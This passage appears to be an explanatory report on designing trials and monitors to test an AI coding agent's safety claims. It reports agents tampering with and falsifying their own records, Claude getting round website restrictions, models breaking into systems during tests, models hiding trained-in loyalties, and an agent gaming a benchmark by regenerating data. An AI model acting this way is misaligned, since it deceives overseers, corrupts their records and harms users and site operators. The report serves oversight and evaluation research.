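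The readers also had something like a conflict of interest, because they were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Nearly all the other agents were instances of an internal research model that METR could not use. METR noticed that the readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, a reader's summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the readers lied, but it was not confident that it would have noticed.

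Some of the findings depend much less on judgement than others. Ordinary software can largely count how many agents posted messages, which METR puts at roughly 1,200. Deciding how many agents wanted to tamper with their own records takes more judgement. The readers found clear interest in at least 20% of agents, while earlier estimates, which used a looser definition that included some related behaviour, were around 50%. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, so the coding agent's developer should keep its logs where the agent can't change them.

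A longer investigation could check more of the readers' work, but it would cost more. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents over an initial eight weeks. If it used credits at the same daily rate, the total would be about $3.7 million, excluding staff pay.

### How long failures go unnoticed

In October 2026, Anthropic published a review of less severe cases. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and when the company used it internally. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026), some of the affected sites were run by the US government. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

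An unwanted form submission is hard to catch because agents routinely submit forms. A monitor that looks for break-ins would likely miss it. Anthropic's September search was similarly limited. It ruled out only other cases at least as severe as the break-ins, so it is consistent with the October review.

Even serious failures can go unnoticed for some time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in the Hugging Face incident to realise that its own models were responsible. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which models used tools. The incident that Anthropic's first search missed happened in January and came to light in August.

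Even if the claim is true, such delays would harm many customers at the coding agent's scale. With 10 losses a day, about 70 customers would lose data before the developer began to look for the cause if the delay were a week, and about 2,100 if it were seven months. A monitor that catches 80% of losses within an hour may therefore protect customers better than one that catches 95% after a month, although the second gives a more complete count for checking the claim.

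## Designing a trial at larger scale

Suppose the coding agent's developer has built a checker for data loss with the same two stages as the monitor in the previous section, a small scorer and a large judge. The checker worked well on short sessions from the agent's small version. The developer now wants to use it to test the claim that the large version causes fewer than one data loss per million sessions.

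A trial should first show that the checker has a predictable cost and finds known faults in full-size sessions. The checker's verdicts should also agree with independent ground truth and stay the same when the developer reruns the checker, updates the agent or gets a different mix of customers.

### Writing down what would count as failure

The developer should decide what counts as failure before seeing any results. Otherwise, if the checker misses 12 of 200 planted losses, somebody may decide afterwards that catching 94% is good enough, or that half of the missed losses were unfair.

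In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour in real use, such as lying about its tools. They publicly registered three hypotheses, along with the tests they would use to evaluate them.

Their first hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next. The data did not support this, as the forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. The second was that the forecasts would beat estimates based on collections of difficult prompts. The evidence first looked strong (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake that had made the rival estimates look worse than they were. Correcting it gave p = 0.047, which they say should not count as confirmation because they made the correction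 after seeing the outcomes. The original plan is public, so readers can check the results against it.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. This threshold comes from a calculation that the coding agent's developer could copy. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 replies. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The weak point is the assumption that the audit would notice anything that appeared ten times, which the researchers did not test by planting examples.

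Registering a trial also makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result. When METR researchers reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, outsiders can't tell from a published review whether the company vetoed others.

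### Predicting the cost of the largest size

The cost of a procedure often grows as a power of model size:

**cost = a × Nᵇ**

Such a curve has two adjustable constants, so it always fits measurements at two sizes perfectly. A third size shows whether the curve bends. Predicting the result at a fourth size before measuring it tests whether the curve holds beyond the data used to fit it. The developer should therefore use at least four sizes, and the largest should be the size it cares about.

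Suppose a session costs $0.001 with a 1-billion-parameter model, $0.025 with 5 billion parameters and $0.625 with 25 billion. Each fivefold increase in size multiplies the cost by 25, so the exponent b is 2 and the predicted cost per session at 100 billion parameters is $10. Cost rises this quickly because larger models cost more per token and also run longer jobs.

Computation may not grow this regularly in practice. If the model uses an ordinary design, the attention formula given earlier implies that a million-token session on the large version takes about eight times as much computation for attention as for everything else. In the small version's 10,000-token sessions, attention takes less than half as much as everything else. A developer who scaled up the small version's computation only by parameters and session length would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of about six.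 Measurements at the sizes in between would reveal most of this before anyone committed to a budget.

### How many faults to plant

A checker that catches a share s of all faults will find all n planted faults with probability sⁿ. For s = 0.95 and n = 59, this probability is 4.8%, so finding all 59 supports a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

The main claim would require 3 million clean sessions with a perfect checker, so the developer has to divide 3 million by this detection rate to get the number of sessions needed.

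| Seeded faults, all found | Detection rate supported | Clean sessions needed | Cost of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 80% | 3.75 million | $37.5 million |
| 59 | 95% | 3.16 million | $31.6 million |
| 299 | 99% | 3.03 million | $30.3 million |

Planting 45 more faults therefore saves $5.9 million. Each fault costs about $20, half for the session and half for checking it, plus perhaps an hour of someone's time to design the fault and confirm that data disappeared. The next 240 faults save another $1.3 million, which is still worth the cost.

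The detection rate and the failure rate now each have a 5% risk of error, so the combined claim has at least 90% confidence. The developer could restore 95% confidence by halving each risk to 2.5%, which takes 72 faults and 3.9 million sessions.

A test that allows no misses will often reject a good checker. A checker that catches 99% of faults has only a 55% chance of finding all 59. The developer can instead plant 208 faults and allow up to five misses, which supports the same 95% detection rate. The good checker then passes 98% of the time.

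The faults also have to differ from one another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have a hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at the behaviour. It tried each tool 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per tool, but there were only 14 different behaviours. Even identifying all 14 every time would have supported only the claim that the investigator can find at least 81% of such behaviours.

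Its actual success rate with the best tool was 58%, but this depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The rate averaged about 85% for models trained on documents describing the behaviour and about 31% for models trained on example conversations. A trial that used only one of these methods would have given a very different estimate of how well the tool works.

Every model in that comparison had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator knew it was looking for one. The developer should mix planted losses with clean sessions, so that the trial also measures false alarms, and hide which are which from the people running the checker.

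### Planted faults and natural ones

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, compared how well eight fuzzers found planted and natural bugs. Fuzzers are programs that feed software altered inputs until it crashes. Over more than 80 years of processor time, they found most of the bugs that people or tools had planted, but none of the 50 or more known natural bugs in the same software.

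Part of the explanation is that the planting software mostly put bugs along paths that the program followed on an ordinary input. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Natural bugs that survive years of testing tend to be in places that tests rarely reach.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of the natural bugs could not have shown up in the experiment. Most could be noticed only with a memory-checking tool, and 17 needed different command-line settings. But the coding agent's developer can also run tests in which some real failures cannot occur. If test sessions never include a full disk, the checker may find every planted loss without ever being tested on the kind that a full disk causes.

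Planting a flaw can also leave clues to it. Many of the bugs in Bundt and colleagues' tests crashed the program when the input contained a particular number. One fuzzer found 15 of 861 planted bugs, but 655 when it had a list of the numbers that appeared in the program. Language models can contain similar clues. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models to believe false facts. Asking the models whether they held any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted fact, because the training documents had described it as surprising.

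Planted faults are sometimes harder to find than natural ones would be. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 versions of a small model that researchers had trained to have odd habits. A tool that translates activations into likely words tended to reveal the habit more clearly in versions that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge. Careless training had damaged the others, which made the tool look less effective than it was. They recommend checking that a model with a planted fault has kept its old abilities and still writes and reasons like the original. If it doesn't, averaging its parameters with the original's can restore much of this while keeping the fault.

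For the coding agent, the trial should include situations in which the agent might go wrong by itself, such as two folders with nearly the same name or an ambiguous request to clean up a project, and keep the sessions in which it does. This is better than the crudest approach, secretly telling the agent to delete a file, because that deletion may look nothing like a real mistake. A separate team that hasn't seen how the checker works should create the situations.

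The developer should also test the checker on any available natural losses, including those from old incidents and customers' complaints. Another place to look for natural faults is in conversations where the user's mood worsens. OpenAI reports that such ChatGPT conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour, but searching them misses faults that users don't notice. If the checker finds 95% of planted losses but only 12 of 20 natural ones, the developer should use the second figure to judge how well it detects real losses.

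### Independent labels and changed conditions

Seeded faults don't show whether the checker judges permission correctly in ordinary cases. For that, people should label a random sample of deletions without seeing the checker's verdicts, and ask the customer if the record is unclear. To estimate an agreement rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, they need

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²**

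With p near 90% and a margin of 3 points, the sample is about 384 deletions. At half an hour per deletion, two people labelling all of them separately would spend a combined 384 hours.

A high agreement rate can be misleading. If customers had authorised 90% of the deletions, a checker that approved every deletion would agree with people 90% of the time. But it would miss all the seeded faults, so the developer needs both tests.

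The developer should then change things that might affect the verdict:

- **Reruns.** The judge may reach a different verdict on the same session. Two more passes over the 208 seeded sessions cost about $4,200.
- **Traffic.** A new set of 208 faults should come from customers and kinds of project that played no part in building the checker. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's time in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this.
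- **Model version.** A further 208 faults should come from the next version of the agent, whose mistakes may look different.
- **Evaluation awareness.** The agent should do the same kind of work in sessions that look like tests and in sessions that look real.

Because data loss is too rare to compare directly, the last comparison can use something more common, such as how often the agent asks before deleting a file. If the agent normally asks 90% of the time, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 576 sessions of each kind, by the earlier formula for comparing two agents. The sessions cost about $11,500.

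OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. If the agent behaves worse in the realistic sessions, the developer should stop counting the other sessions as evidence for the claim.

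### Replaying past traffic

The safest source of realistic sessions is work that customers have already done. In December 2025, OpenAI published an early account of tests based on real ChatGPT use. Williams and colleagues later applied the idea to four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and graded that reply without showing it to any user.

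OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts from replayed conversations typically differed from the rates measured after release by a factor of 1.5. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least that factor and that could also be compared using difficult prompts, replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests.

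The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between OpenAI's replay software and its live system. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so making the replay software more like the live system should improve the forecasts a lot.

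Agents are harder to replay because they change the files and databases they work with. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access. A judge model that had to pick out the real session did no better than guessing. But a convincing imitation can still be wrong. If the imitated tool reports that a file copy succeeded when the real one would have failed halfway, replay will hide the kind of loss the developer is looking for.

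Replay also shows only how a new model handles old requests, but customers may give a better agent harder jobs or connect it to new tools. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so a replay of that size could not test a one-in-a-million claim.

Outside auditors have less data to replay. OpenAI tested whether about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, could replace private data. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and replaying WildChat conversations identified the better of two models 64% of the time. This is useful for rough comparisons of chatbots, but nobody has shown that the approach works for coding agents.

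### Running unseen, then releasing in stages

In shadow running, a new system receives live inputs but its outputs have no effect. This suits the checker because it only reads sessions, so the developer can run it on current traffic and count its alarms without bothering anyone. The test can't show how customers would respond to those alarms, or whether the agent would behave differently once the checker could block its actions.

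Shadow testing suits the agent less well. The customer works with the current version while the new version does the same job on a copy of the files. Once the two versions make different choices, the customer's next message responds to work that the new version hasn't done. In a session of a million tokens, most of the record may come after that point. Each duplicate session also costs $10 that no customer pays.

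The copy also has to be properly isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four break-ins described earlier happened in evaluations built by the same partner. If a developer runs a faulty test environment thousands of times, every run has the same fault.

Staged release gives the new version to a small share of customers first. It is the only one of these methods in which the agent's actions have real consequences and customers react to them. It limits customers' exposure to failures but doesn't eliminate it. If the new version handled 1% of sessions, an agent at the permitted failure rate would destroy someone's data about once every ten days. The developer can reduce the harm by keeping a hidden copy of everything the agent deletes, as long as this includes files it overwrites.

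The early customers should be chosen at random, because volunteers are likely to be more experienced and more careful. Even so, an attacker may wait until everybody has the new version, and the developer learns little about rare failures from a small first stage. After one day at 1%, the developer has 100,000 sessions, the same number as it had before the trial began.

### A complete plan

The table combines these tests into one trial, with the cheapest stages first. Its costs are based on the earlier assumption that the scorer flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions, so checking costs about $0.11 per session. Replay costs twice as much as an ordinary session because it also runs a model that imitates the tools.

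| Stage | What the developer does | Cost | Result that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost | Runs 200 sessions at each of four model sizes | $2,200 | Full-size cost more than twice the prediction |
| 2. Seeded faults | Checks 208 planted losses and the 100,000 existing clean sessions | $15,000 | Six misses, or more than 200 clean sessions flagged |
| 3. Ground truth | Has two people label 384 deletions | 384 hours | Fewer than 346 verdicts that match |
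| 4. Changes | Reruns stage 2's faults, tries two new sets of 208 and compares test-like with realistic sessions | $24,000 | Six misses in any set or rerun, or behaviour at least 5 points worse in realistic sessions |
| 5. Replay | Replays 20,000 past sessions that involved deletions | $400,000 | Four losses |
| 6. Shadow running | Runs the checker on 1% of live sessions for a week | $77,000 | More than 1,400 sessions flagged |
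| 7. Staged release | Gives the new version 1% of sessions for 10 days, then 10% for 11 days | $1.3 million | Four losses in the first million sessions, or six in total |

The first four stages cost about $41,000 and should expose most bad checkers before the developer spends most of the budget. The whole trial costs about $1.8 million and takes about 1,100 hours of work, mostly for planting faults and labelling deletions.

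The limit of four losses in stage 5 comes from the claim about the agent. If 2% of sessions involve deletions and losses happen only in those, the claim allows one loss in 20,000 such sessions. An agent that just meets the claim would average one loss in the stage and would have four or more only 2% of the time. Fewer than four losses would not prove the claim, partly because the developer chose these sessions by what the old version did, and the new version might delete files in sessions where the old one never would.

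Stage 7 tests the claim itself. According to the earlier table, a test that allows up to five losses needs 10.5 million sessions, or about 11 million if the checker catches 95% of losses. The release provides 12 million. An agent that destroys data at the permitted rate has about a 3% chance of passing. An agent at half that rate passes about half the time, and one that destroys data once in 10 million sessions passes more than 99% of the time.

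This is far cheaper than paying $31.6 million for test sessions, because customers pay for their own sessions, but they also take the risk. An agent at the permitted rate would cause about 12 losses if it completed stage 7, although the stopping rule would usually end the release earlier. If the developer can't keep reliable copies of deleted data, paying for the test sessions is more responsible.

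After a failure, the developer may repair the checker or the agent and try again. Each new attempt needs new seeded faults, because anyone who repairs a checker will make sure it catches the old ones. The final report should state the number of attempts, since each one is another chance to pass by luck.

### What trials can settle

This plan works because a missing file is easy to define and somebody can usually confirm that it is gone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that claims about losing control of AI lack this advantage. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra thinks companies' claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, so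 the urgent task is to produce much more evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out numbered claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", and acknowledges that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A trial could refute the claim about expected harm only if people agreed beforehand on what they would observe if the expected harm were not low.

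More access doesn't necessarily settle such questions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers saw a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR says in its related assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

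Cotra proposes that outside investigators work like scientists, testing a hypothesis in many ways and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists could judge both the risk and the investigators. Cotra accepts that confidentiality limits what they can publish. Seeded faults can also help, since AuditBench shows that researchers can plant a hidden loyalty in a model and measure how often a method finds it. But researchers have few natural examples of models with hidden dangerous goals, so they can't yet compare planted faults with natural ones, as Bundt and colleagues did for software bugs.

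Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, objects to the timing of most trials. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Hobbhahn wrote in a post that Axios quotes, because a smart misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing support this. A staged release does not protect against such failures, and an evaluation just before release comes too late to prevent them.

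For the coding agent, this means testing checkpoints during training, in a sealed environment with monitoring already running. Running each of the 500 test tasks once at each of ten checkpoints would cost $50,000. These tests can't replace the later stages, because further training can change the agent. They also carry some of the risk they are meant to measure. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that people will struggle to build a secure enclosure for a system far more intelligent than they are.

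Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, treat assurance as a problem of dividing limited resources. In their view, even a formal proof leaves two gaps, because the written requirements never fully capture what people want and the test environment never fully matches the real world. In one of their examples, an AI agent had to speed up a data store. The requirements didn't say that the store had to keep the data it was given, and the test data was predictable, so the agent's program could regenerate the data instead of storing it. This made the store six times faster, and it passed every test.

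Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify these gaps as closed in a changing world, so developers should keep narrowing them with evidence from real use. They also argue that developers should divide the work among human judgement, AI agents and computation to reach the required assurance at the lowest cost. They expect human judgement and realistic tests to be the scarcest resources. The coding agent's trial fits this expectation, since planting 45 extra faults takes about a week of one person's time and saves $5.9 million of computation.

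This approach depends on having a required level of assurance and a way to tell when a developer has reached it. The coding agent's developer has both. Cotra objects that nobody has a settled way to measure progress on loss of control, so there is no reliable basis for dividing the budget. Learning from real use also assumes that people can recover from failures. The coding agent's developer can restore a deleted database from a copy, but if a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no chance to try again.
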